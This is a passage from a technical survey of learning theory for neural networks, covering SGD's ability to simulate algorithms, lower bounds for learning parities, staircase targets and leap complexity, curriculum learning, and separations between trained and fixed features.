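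The proof first shows how a gradient step can answer a query. The model is f(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is a list of 1s and 0s giving yes/no answers about x, and w starts at 0. The model initially predicts 1 for every input, so with labels 0 and 1, only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient of the squared loss. After one step of size 1, w equals the batch average of Φ(x) over those examples, counting the others as zero. These averages answer the query, and the network can use them to choose the next one.

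Each answer is an average of zeros and ones over b examples, so it is a multiple of 1/b, and rounding gives the exact count if the error is below 1/(2b). The network can then use these counts to extract a single example from a batch. It stores the first few bits of an example as a prefix. From each new batch, it obtains the number of examples that begin with this prefix and how many of those have a 1 in each later position. If several match, it extends the prefix by one bit, chosen at random in proportion to the counts. If exactly one matches, the counts for the later positions are all 0 or 1 and are the remaining bits of that example. With random inputs and b = 64, a prefix of about six bits usually leaves only one or two matches.

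Full-batch gradient descent, which reuses a fixed training set of m examples at every step, can also simulate any algorithm that learns from those examples if ρ < 1/(8m). For a million examples, this condition requires 23 bits of precision.

### Why every lower bound restricts something

Abbe and Sandon's theorem implies that if SGD cannot learn a class of targets in polynomial time on any polynomial-size network, from any starting weights computable in polynomial time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from examples. Parities can be learned in polynomial time, so no such lower bound holds for them. For any other class of quickly computable targets, proving such a lower bound would also prove that P ≠ NP, the best-known open conjecture in complexity theory, which states that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. This is because if P =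 NP, an efficient algorithm could always find a small circuit that fits the examples, which is enough for learning.

For any chosen c, one network can learn every class that some algorithm can learn with at most d^c examples and d^c steps per example. It runs all programs of up to log log d bits in parallel, tests them on new examples and keeps the best. For d = 65,536, this covers only programs of at most four bits, so the guarantee is useful only when d is astronomically large. The theorem does not provide one network that learns everything, because such a network would efficiently learn every quickly computable function, which is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

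Proven lower bounds avoid this obstacle in several ways. Many, including Kearns's, restrict the information in each gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that such bounds apply most cleanly to noisy population gradient descent, or to training that correlational queries can simulate. Furman and colleagues instead exclude stochastic methods from their definition of gradient descent.

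Abbe and Sandon show that SGD needs at least about 2^(d/24) steps to learn parities on any network if every weight has about log d bits and each step changes far fewer than d/log d weights. Under these conditions, each step can write far fewer than d bits. The bound does not apply to the purpose-built network because it stores a whole example, d + 1 bits, in a single step.

Other bounds restrict the network and its starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir assume one hidden ReLU layer, Gaussian starting weights and added noise. Barzilai and Shamir prove bounds for unmodified SGD, but assume a linear first layer and stochastic gradients that are not dominated by rare large values.

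Another approach is to assume, without proof, that parities with randomly wrong labels are hard to learn. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) does this for plain SGD on fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights. The target is the sum of all d inputs modulo 8, with Gaussian noise on the labels. Gaussian weights are symmetric around zero, so reversing the sign of any input doesn't change how training behaves. A network that learns this target would therefore also learn it after an unknown set of inputs had changed sign, which is impossible in polynomial time under the assumption.

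### What counts as a natural network

Researchers often say their lower bounds apply to "natural" networks, but the term has no agreed definition. Abbe and Boix-Adserà propose one based on symmetry, calling a training method regular if many transformations of the data leave its behaviour unchanged. These transformations include rotations of the input for fully connected networks with Gaussian weights, and reorderings of the tokens for transformers without position information.

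The purpose-built network would still learn parity if one connected its inputs in a random order, which would make training treat all orderings alike. Symmetry alone therefore does not rule out the network, so the result on sums modulo 8 also needs a cryptographic assumption.

Other definitions restrict the network's components. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues use an activation with five linear pieces, including a flat one in the middle. ReLU neurons could replace it only if some weights stayed fixed during training. They also cite work showing that requiring the output to start near zero can alone change what gradient descent learns. That requirement would exclude Abbe and Sandon's first network, whose output is always 1 or −1.

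In 2026, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues asked whether a natural network that learns a class under every input distribution needs time at least roughly equal to the class's dimension complexity. Dimension complexity is the smallest number of fixed features from which linear predictors can represent every target in the class. If the network need not be natural, the answer is no, because parities have exponential dimension complexity and the purpose-built network learns them quickly. *VALG* (2026) makes the question precise by requiring a fully connected ReLU network trained by SGD.

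Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, answers no even for a network that many would call natural, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random starting weights. But its neurons are grouped into blocks that match the known blocks of the target, and training takes one step on the hidden layer, using only the signs of the gradient, before fitting the output layer. This is much closer to ordinary training than a simulated circuit is, but it does not satisfy the stricter wording in *VALG*.

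These results don't suggest that networks in use can learn parities of many bits. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues write that their construction "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". Abbe and Sandon call their choice of network and parameters unreasonable in many ways, and note that running the original algorithm directly is far more efficient. They sketch a version with a lower learning rate, in which each memory value starts at a local maximum of the loss and a small push sends it to one side, but they do not prove that it works.

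The construction shows that the failure on parity comes from the combination of architecture, starting weights and precision, not from SGD alone. Lower bounds for Gaussian starting weights therefore do not cover fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights. However, there is no reason to expect ordinary pretraining to produce an intact circuit for Gaussian elimination.

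## Parity of few bits and staircase targets

Ordinary networks fail on the parity of many random bits, but they can learn the parity of three or four bits hidden among dozens. If only k of the d input bits matter, the number of candidate subsets falls from 2^d to C(d, k), the number of ways to choose k bits from d. For 3 bits out of 50, this is 19,600 subsets instead of about 10^15, and for 5 out of 100 it is about 75 million instead of about 10^30. The statistical-query bound shrinks in the same way. The C(d, k) parities of k bits are uncorrelated with each other, so for fixed k the number of queries times the number of examples behind each query must be at least about d^k.

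The difficulty lies in searching for the right subset, since it takes little data to identify it. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so for 3 bits out of 50, 25 examples single out the right subset with probability above 99.9%. Researchers believe that with even slightly noisy labels, every algorithm needs d^(ck) steps to find k bits out of d, for some constant c > 0.

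### No credit for a partly correct subset

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄. Different parities have correlation zero, so the guess is right on exactly half of all inputs. The guess x₇x₈x₉, which has no bit in common with the label, is also right on half. A learner that tests parities one by one therefore can't tell that two of the three bits in x₁x₂x₄ are correct.

The majority vote of three bits is much easier to learn than their parity. Each of the three bits has correlation ½ with the label, so a learner can find them by testing the 50 inputs one at a time. With parity, the learner seems to have to test all 19,600 three-bit subsets.

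### A long plateau and a sudden drop

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested whether ordinary training can find the subset. They used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered, and drew fresh examples at every step. Their networks included:

- networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, with ReLU or z^k as the activation function;
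- single neurons with a zigzag or sinusoidal activation;
- a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models;
- the PolyNet, which multiplies k linear functions of the input.

For nearly every combination of architecture, loss, starting distribution and batch size from 1 to 1,024, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. The transformer, and networks with only k hidden neurons, needed batches of at least 16. The criterion is lenient because it requires only a fifth of runs to succeed at the best learning rate, but fully connected networks have no built-in preference for functions of few bits.

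In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. Three results suggest that the networks were not learning by random search, although random search could produce the same curve. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million repeated runs. Runs that began from the same weights but used different examples finished at similar times. Widening the network also helped less and less, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of neurons searching in parallel.

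"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" found steady progress during the loss plateau by tracking the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This number grew throughout the plateau, and it grew differently when the network trained on pure noise. Someone watching only the loss curve would have had no reason to continue the run.

The number of steps grew roughly like d^(αk) for a small constant α, close to the statistical-query bound. But the exponent increased for larger inputs, so these experiments don't show that ordinary SGD's step count stays close to d^k as d grows.

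Training can also succeed on a fixed set of examples. When the set was small, Barak and colleagues often saw the network fit the training data long before it predicted new inputs correctly, a delay known as grokking. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), standard training reached 100% accuracy on new inputs without this delay, using about 300 examples, each with 20 bits, 3 of which were relevant.

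### The Fourier gap

The signal comes from the neuron's nonlinearity. Take a single ReLU neuron whose input weights are all 1, with the correlation loss. The population gradient for weight i is

−E[χ_S(x) · xᵢ · 1{x₁ + … + x_d ≥ 0}].

If bit i belongs to S, then χ_S(x)xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 bits, because xᵢ² = 1. Otherwise, it is the parity of k + 1 bits. Each gradient entry is therefore, up to sign, a Fourier coefficient of the same threshold function, taken over k − 1 bits if bit i is in S and k + 1 bits if it isn't. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the magnitudes of these two coefficients the Fourier gap.

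For d = 31 and k = 4, the coefficients are about 0.0025 and 0.0003. A few hundred thousand examples are enough to tell them apart for one bit. In general the gap is about d^(−(k−1)/2), so estimating the gradient accurately takes about d^(k−1) examples. For odd k both coefficients are zero because a majority vote is uncorrelated with parities of an even number of bits, so the neuron needs a shifted threshold.

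Single bits can therefore give gradient descent a signal. A parity different from the target has zero correlation with it, but a threshold function correlates slightly with every parity of a small, odd number of bits, and the correlation is stronger for parities of fewer bits.

For even k, Barak and colleagues prove that SGD with the hinge loss learns any k-bit parity on a ReLU network whose width is about 2^k, up to factors of k and the logarithm of the accuracy. The theorem requires starting weights of ±1 and batches of more than d^k examples, which are large enough that the right bits already stand out after one step. It doesn't explain why SGD also succeeded in their experiments with batches of one or with Gaussian starting weights.

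"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" explains the plateau with an idealised PolyNet that splits the inputs into k blocks of m = d/k bits, each containing one relevant bit. The network computes one weighted sum per block and multiplies the k sums. With the correlation loss, the gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and a relevant weight w grows at rate w^(k−1). If all weights start at 1, the output is useless until w exceeds about √m, the typical size of the sum of the irrelevant bits in a block. For k ≥ 3, w reaches √m after a fraction 1 − m^(1−k/2) of the time it takes to become infinite, which is 96% for d = 100 and k = 4. Accuracy therefore improves only near the end of the run, although w grows throughout.

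### Matching the lower bound

The theorem for ReLU networks uses about d^(k+1) examples in total, more than the lower bound. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap with sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

The network has one hidden layer of neurons a(w·x)^k. The output weights a are fixed at ±1, and the input weights start at ±1. For the correlation loss, the population gradient for a relevant weight is, up to sign, k!·a times the product of the neuron's other relevant weights. For an irrelevant weight it is zero, because expanding (w·x)^(k−1) never produces a product of k + 1 different inputs. The algorithm ignores gradient entries smaller than 0.1·k! and shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

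In about half of the neurons, a has the same sign as the product of the relevant weights. In these neurons, the gradient step exactly cancels the shrinkage of the relevant weights, so they stay at ±1. All other weights in the network decay exponentially. After a number of steps proportional to k log d, only the relevant weights of these neurons remain, and the neurons together compute the parity.

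The batch must contain about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, to keep sampling errors below the threshold. Each example requires computing d gradient entries per neuron, and the width is exponential in k but independent of d. The total number of gradient entries is therefore about d^k for fixed k, as in the lower bound.

The proof assumes uniform inputs, k no larger than about √d, and an activation function and threshold chosen to suit k, so the learner must know how many bits matter. It does not cover ReLU networks. Kou and colleagues note that sign SGD depends on the coordinate system and might do worse when the data's coordinate system is unknown.

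### Trading width for precision

Representing a parity of k bits takes a number of hidden neurons proportional to k, but learning it may take many more. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) study how many neurons learning takes when an adversary can change each gradient entry by up to τ. They measure effective width, the smallest number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all hidden neurons, so two copies of a neuron count once.

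The lower bound applies to any learner that leaves its hidden layer unchanged when every reported gradient is zero. If the initial effective width is too small, zero is a valid answer to every query for at least two targets, so the hidden layer never changes. For k-bit parities, the critical width is about d^(k−1)τ², up to logarithmic factors.

A construction with tanh neurons that each sum only s of the d inputs shows why width and precision can be traded for each other. A relevant bit produces a gradient signal of size about s^(−(k−1)/2) if some neuron's group contains the other k − 1 relevant bits. With d = 100 and k = 3, a neuron that sums nearly all the inputs gives a signal of about 0.01, which takes roughly 10,000 examples to detect. Groups of 10 inputs give a signal of about 0.1, which takes only about 100 examples, but covering all pairs of inputs takes about 100 neurons, times a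 logarithmic factor. The product of width and examples is about d^(k−1) in both cases.

To apply this to a training run, Singh and colleagues assume that each step adds about the same amount of information, even though the network changes during training. They also measure width after replacing every weight by its absolute value. Without that replacement, the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of d. In experiments with k = 3, the effective width summed over all training steps grew roughly like d², as predicted, but d ranged only from 5 to 11. At d = 10, increasing the width kept speeding up the fit to the training data, but beyond a certain width the network took longer to become accurate on new data.

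### Adding easier terms to the target

Now keep the network and change the target. Compare

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The parity x₁x₂x₃ and the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ both depend on three unknown bits of a d-bit input, and any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either. Gradient descent learns the staircase much more easily than the parity.

For a hidden neuron σ(w·x), the correlation loss pushes weight wᵢ in proportion to E[f*(x)σ′(w·x)xᵢ], where f* is the target. If the weights are small, σ′(z) is roughly c₀ + c₁z + c₂z². With the longer target, training proceeds in three stages:

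- The term x₁ pushes w₁ with strength c₀, however small the other weights are, so w₁ grows immediately.
- The term x₁x₂ pushes w₂ with strength c₁w₁. This is tiny at the start, when weights have size about 1/√d, and becomes substantial once w₁ has grown.
- The term x₁x₂x₃ pushes w₃ with strength 2c₂w₁w₂, so w₃ starts to grow once w₁ and w₂ are both large.

If the whole target is x₁x₂x₃, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two weights. All three weights have to grow together, starting from gradients of size about 1/d.

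A rough calculation gives the number of steps T for a step size η and one fresh example per step. The relevant weights start at about 1/√d and grow at a rate proportional to their square, so they escape when ηT reaches about √d. The randomness of single examples also moves every weight by about η√T, which must stay below 1/√d. Meeting both conditions takes about d² steps. For the longer target, ηT only has to reach a constant, so about d steps are enough. With d = 1,000, the first target takes about a million steps and the longer one about a thousand, ignoring constants.

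### The merged-staircase condition

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) determines almost exactly which targets SGD can learn with a number of examples proportional to d. A target written as a weighted sum of parities has the merged-staircase property if one can order the parities so that each contains at most one bit that doesn't appear in the earlier ones.

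The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ has the property. So does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, because the last product contains no new bit. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because x₃x₄ adds two new bits at once.

The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ is an example of why the condition is necessary. In the limit of large d, the weights on the relevant bits start at zero. For this target, w₂ and w₃ are equal by symmetry, and the gradient for each is proportional to their shared value, so both stay at zero.

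The property is not quite sufficient for SGD to learn a target. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has it, but swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves the target unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the network keeps its weights on bits 1 and 2 equal in every neuron. It therefore gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, although only x₁x₃ occurs in the target. Still, for any set of parities with the property, almost every choice of coefficients gives a target that SGD learns.

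These theorems apply to networks with one hidden layer, trained on fresh examples with uniform inputs, when the number of relevant bits is fixed and a simpler continuous process closely approximates training. The sufficiency proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other. For P relevant bits, it uses an activation function that is a polynomial of degree 2^(8P) near zero, so the degree is about 17 million for P = 3. For simple staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, many smooth activation functions work.

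### Leap complexity

If a target is not a merged staircase, its training time is determined by how many new bits must be learned at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the leap of the target. For a given order of the target's parities, they find the largest number of new bits that any parity adds, and the leap is the smallest such number over all orders. Merged staircases have leap 1, and a single parity of k bits has leap k.

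They conjecture that SGD with one fresh example per step needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps for a target of leap L, up to logarithmic factors. One step costs about d operations per neuron, so the total time for a network of fixed size is about d^max(L, 2). For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂⋯x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂⋯x₆ | 3 | 10⁴ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₆ | 1 | 100 |

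The conjecture covers fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric starting weights, and targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs. Like the merged-staircase theorem, it excludes rare coincidences among the target's coefficients. The proof covers only Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, trained one layer at a time with an extra operation that keeps the weights bounded. It also requires the relevant directions to be individual inputs, and for targets with several terms it assumes nested products. The matching lower bound, d^L for inputs of ±1, holds for correlational queries rather than for SGD itself.

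An experiment without these modifications gave results consistent with this account. For d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a 300-neuron network together on the sum of x₁ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, which add 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The network learned the four terms in order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, with a plateau before each drop in the error. During each plateau, the weights stay near a saddle point until the network starts to learn the next group of bits.

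The same stages appear in very small problems. According to *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), the sum of two ReLU neurons on Gaussian inputs has leap 2, although each neuron alone has leap 1. Training first finds the direction midway between the two neurons and later the direction that separates them, because the separating direction has a weaker signal. For deep networks, *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to hierarchical staircases.

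A small leap helps less when many bits matter. A target of leap 1 can include a single-bit term for every relevant bit, plus a parity of many of those bits. SGD would find the relevant bits quickly but might still be unable to compute the parity, for the same reasons that parities of many bits are hard to learn on their own.

### Biased inputs

Changing the inputs can also turn a single parity into a staircase. Suppose that each bit has mean μ, and write xᵢ = μ + uᵢ, where uᵢ has mean zero. Then

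x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + μ(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃.

For uniform inputs, μ = 0 and only the last term remains. For any other μ between −1 and 1, the target contains terms with one, two and three bits, so its leap falls from 3 to 1. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) studies the same effect for a wider class of targets.

*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) uses biased inputs to learn parities under the uniform distribution. The biased inputs reveal the relevant bits one at a time, as in the earlier example with 15 relevant bits out of 30. If 20 bits out of 100 matter and each bit equals +1 with probability 39/40, several thousand examples are enough to find them, although there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible subsets of that size.

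But finding the bits is not enough. A fully connected network trained only on the biased strings fits them well but still makes many errors on uniform ones. Of 100 bits, two or three are −1 on average in a biased string, compared with about fifty in a uniform one. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train on biased inputs first and then on uniform ones. Training on examples in a deliberate order is called curriculum learning.

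They prove that for even k, this takes a number of operations polynomial in d, with an exponent that doesn't depend on k. The bound for the hinge loss is about d¹⁹, which is 10³⁸ for d = 100. A less common loss, based on the covariance between prediction and label, lowers it to about d³k⁸. In practice, the method was far quicker than these bounds. A ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons learned the parity of 20 out of 100 bits in 16,000 epochs, while the same network without a curriculum was still no better than chance after 25,000. With the curriculum, the error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% throughout the biased phase and dropped quickly after the switch.

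### Reordering a fixed dataset

This method requires labelled examples from a distribution the learner chooses, which most datasets don't offer. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, start from a dataset in which a small fraction of the inputs consists mostly of +1s and the rest are uniformly random. The learner identifies the biased inputs by counting −1s, without knowing the target, and trains on them first.

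For parities of a fixed number k ≥ 6 of bits, they prove that a ReLU network trained with a curriculum learns in a number of steps proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. If the fraction of biased examples is below about d⁻⁴, noisy SGD on randomly ordered data needs at least about d² steps on any fully connected network of similar size. This separation is polynomial, unlike the exponential ones for parities of many bits. The lower bound also requires batches at least as large as the inverse square of the biased fraction, which for d = 100 means at least about 10¹⁶ examples per batch.

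The experiments used more ordinary settings, with batches of 64, all layers trained together, and a network with four hidden layers learning the parity of 5 out of 100 bits. When 1% of the inputs were biased, 100,000 examples were enough with the curriculum. With very few biased inputs, standard training needed about a million examples, the same as on purely uniform data. When half the inputs were biased, the curriculum increased the number of steps.

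The strategy fails on some targets. Cornacchia and Mossel construct one that equals the parity of one subset when the number of +1s in the input is below a cutoff, and the parity of a disjoint subset otherwise. Biased inputs from below the cutoff contain no information about the second subset. They prove that for any curriculum with a bounded number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails for some cutoff if the size of the second subset grows with d. They conjecture that shifting the bias gradually during training would avoid this failure.

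The curriculum of Abbe and colleagues also helped less on sums of several parities. On x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇⋯x₁₁, it sped up learning of only the five-bit term. It hardly helped on ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂⋯x₆), where the network can easily find the first two bits but must then find four more at once.

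## Trained features against fixed features

A network learns a staircase target quickly because its hidden layer changes during training. The weight on x₁ must grow before the network can find x₂. Some learning methods never change their hidden layer, and some very wide networks barely change theirs. Theorists have proved that keeping the hidden layer fixed or nearly fixed makes certain targets far harder to learn. The first proofs applied only to specially chosen input distributions, but since October 2026 there has been a proof for a case that covers every distribution.

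### Linear prediction over fixed features

A method with fixed features uses a rule chosen independently of the data to turn each input x into a list of N numbers, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_N(x)). It predicts the sign of w·φ(x) and trains only the weights w. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each ±1, the features (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) with weights w = (0, 0, 1) compute their parity. Finding w is a convex problem, so learning is efficient as long as N is polynomial and the features are quick to compute.

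Kernel methods use very long lists of features φ(x) without writing them out. If training penalises large weights, the best weight vector w is a weighted sum of the lists φ(x) of the training examples, so predictions depend only on the inner products K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The kernel K(x, x′) = (1 + x·x′)³ corresponds to a list of all products of up to three inputs. For d = 100 inputs, this list has 176,851 entries, but computing K takes only about a hundred multiplications.

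A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer in which only the output layer is trained. Its features are φᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with random weights that never change.

Training every layer can have nearly the same effect if the network is wide enough. Suppose that the output is a sum over a million neurons, each scaled by 1/1,000. Raising the output by 1 takes a change of only about 0.001 in each neuron's value before scaling, so the hidden weights hardly move. Over such a short distance, the network is close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

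f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, and its features are the entries of the gradient at θ₀, which do not depend on the training data. The corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Theorists say that such a network trains in the kernel regime. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), Daniely and Malach noted that nearly every proof of efficient network training at the time worked this way. By their count, the only exception was a result about learning a single neuron.

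### Dimension complexity

The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest N for which a single map φ into N features lets a linear classifier represent every target in the class. Each target h must have weights w such that h(x) = sign(w·φ(x)) on every input x. The features may be impossible to compute in practice, and the weights may be arbitrarily large.

Such lower bounds also apply to kernels with infinitely many features when the kernel predictor separates the two labels by a wide margin. A modest number of random projections of its features then preserves the signs of all its predictions, so a short list of features can replace the kernel.

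Dimension complexity also describes a property of the label matrix, which has a row for each target, a column for each input and the label ±1 in each cell. If N features are enough, the numbers w·φ(x) form a real matrix with the same signs and rank at most N. Dimension complexity is therefore the lowest rank of any real matrix with those signs, which is called the sign rank of the label matrix.

### Sparse parities with a hint

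Daniely and Malach gave the first exponential separation between trained networks and linear predictors over any fixed features. Their targets are parities of k out of d bits, with k odd. For the parity of a subset A, half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the bits outside A are still uniform, but the bits in A are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. The product of an odd number of equal signs is that sign, so in this half every bit in A equals the label. Over all inputs, each bit in A has correlation ½ with the label and every other bit has correlation zero.

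Fixed features can use this hint, but they cannot compute the parity on the uniform half. The hinge loss is at least 1 − y·f(x), so on uniform inputs the loss of the predictor w·φ(x) is at least 1 − w·c, where c is the vector of correlations between the N features and the parity of A. If the features lie between −1 and 1, Parseval's identity implies that each feature's squared correlations with all parities sum to at most 1. There are at least 16^k subsets of size k when k ≤ d/16, so for an average subset the length of c is at most √N/4^k. The loss on the uniform half therefore stays close to 1 unless N or the length of w is exponential in k.

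Daniely and Malach state the result for both halves together. For any φ and any limit B on the length of w, some subset A has loss at least

½ − √N·B/(2^k·√2).

A loss of ½ is easy to reach, because weights of 1/k on the raw bits in A give zero loss on the biased half and an average loss of 1 on the uniform half. Reaching ¼ for k = 41 requires √N·B to be about 8 × 10¹¹.

Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons capped at 6, and gradient descent trains both layers. The first step includes a penalty on the squared weights that exactly cancels the starting weights, so each neuron is left with only its gradient:

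- For a bit in A, the gradient is large because the bit is correlated with the label.
- For any other bit, the uniform half contributes almost nothing, by the same averaging over subsets as before.
- The biased half also contributes nothing to the other bits if the neuron's starting weights on A add up to zero. Flipping all the bits in A then reverses the label but leaves the neuron's input unchanged, so the two cases cancel.

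At least one neuron in 14√k meets the necessary conditions. After the first step, such a neuron computes a function that depends almost only on the sum of the bits in A, so a combination of these neurons gives the parity. The remaining steps mainly fit the output weights, and the hidden layer changes little.

The theorem needs very large inputs. With q neurons, its error bound includes terms proportional to k⁸/√q and qk/√d, and both are small only if d is much larger than k³⁴. For k = 3, k³⁴ is already about 10¹⁶ bits. The separation is exponential in k and, because k is a tiny power of d, superpolynomial in d.

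An experiment in the same paper used more ordinary data. Models had to classify the sum of a strip of handwritten digits as even or odd. With one digit, a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons was only slightly better than fixed-feature models of similar size, including a version of the network held in the kernel regime. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy and the others barely beat chance. The fixed-feature models might have improved with many more features, so the experiment shows a gap only between models of similar size.

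*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel does better than random guessing.

### The choice of distribution

One objection is that Daniely and Malach chose the inputs to suit the network. Two bits in A agree on 75% of inputs, while any other pair agrees on 50%, so one could find A without the labels. The input distribution also changes with the target. On uniform inputs alone, these correlations vanish and the search for the k bits again takes about d^k time.

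Barzilai points out that all earlier proofs of a computational advantage for learned features hold only for a specific input distribution. In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proved without any assumption on the inputs that a three-layer network learns a certain class of functions. But according to Daniely and Malach, the network's advantage over fixed features is only polynomial.

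A large gap between trained and fixed features is much harder to get when the learning guarantee must hold for every input distribution. Parities don't work, because noisy gradient methods cannot learn them on uniform inputs. The class must be easy to learn on every distribution but impossible to learn with any small set of fixed features.

Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* whether such a class exists, both for networks and for statistical-query algorithms. *VALG* states the exact bounds in question. The first question is whether the dimension complexity is at most a constant times T·S if SGD on a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters learns the class in T steps, with error below ¼ on every input distribution. The second is whether it is at most a constant times m/τ² if a statistical-query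 algorithm does the same with m queries of tolerance τ.

The AI system that *VALG* describes proved that the first answer is yes in one narrow case, where the network has one hidden layer and no constant terms and the target changes sign when all the inputs do. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z for a ReLU σ, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x for any such network f. If no linear rule fits the target, there are d + 1 inputs on which every linear rule makes a mistake. The network must then be wrong on at least one of these inputs or their opposites. So if its error is below 1/(2(d + 1)) on every distribution, some linear rule fits the target, and the raw inputs are good enough as features.

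### An OR of conjunctions

Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, answered no to the statistical-query part of the question. The d = m³ input bits form m known blocks of m² bits each. A conjunction is an AND of some bits and negated bits, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off". Each target in the class has one conjunction per block and is true if at least one conjunction is true.

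In 2010, Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov proved that a particular table of signs has sign rank at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. After a change of sign, every row of that table is a target in Patel's class, so any list of features for the class needs at least 2^(cm) entries.

For the upper bound, suppose that true and false labels are about equally common, since otherwise a constant guess beats 50%. Every input with a true label makes at least one of the m conjunctions true, so some conjunction is true on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. The label is true whenever that conjunction is, so the conjunction predicts the label correctly with probability at least ½ + 1/(5m). Patel searches each block for a predictor almost as good as its best conjunction, using a 2025 algorithm that takes about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries on m² bits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting, a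 standard way to combine many slightly useful predictors, then reduces the error to 1%.

The number of queries is therefore about 2^(m^(2/3)), while the number of features is at least 2^(cm). Patel notes that stronger separations were already known for learners given the input distribution.

### One gradient step that builds counters

Barzilai's network of ReLU neurons learns the same class as Patel's algorithm, which is not a neural network, and does so on every distribution. Its neurons are grouped to match the blocks, and each group receives only its own block's m² bits and their negations. Exactly m² of these 2m² values, called literals, equal 1 on any input.

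Training has two stages:

- The first takes a single step on the hidden layer, using about (m/ε)⁴ examples, where ε is the desired error. For each example, the algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise to the constant in every neuron while it computes the gradient. It then takes one step of sign SGD, which changes each weight by exactly 1, or not at all if the gradient entry is zero.
- The second stage freezes the hidden layer and fits the output weights by SGD, with one new example per step.

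The noise matters because some neurons start with a constant so negative that only the noise can switch them on. Suppose such a neuron is on for only a few examples, all of which satisfy the conjunction of its block. If a literal equals 1 in at least one of these examples, its weight has a non-zero gradient and rises by 1. If it equals 0 in all of them, the gradient is exactly zero and the weight does not change.

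For m = 2, a block has four bits. Let the conjunction be "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", and let the neuron be on for the examples 1100 and 1001. Together, these examples contain every literal except "bit 1 is off" and "bit 3 is on", the two that violate the conjunction. Because the number of active literals is always the same, adding 1 to the weights of the other six has the same effect, up to a constant, as subtracting 1 from the weights of these two. The neuron's input is now a constant minus the number of violations, plus a small remnant of its starting weights. The number of violations is zero for 1000 and two for 0010.

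With few examples, the counter may also include literals irrelevant to the conjunction. Barzilai shows that about m²/r examples are enough to keep its count at or below r on nearly all inputs that satisfy the conjunction. One can pick these examples greedily, since each positive example with a count above r removes more than r literals from the list. Combinations of counters then approximate a polynomial of degree about √r that equals 1 when there are no violations and is close to 0 when there are between 1 and r.

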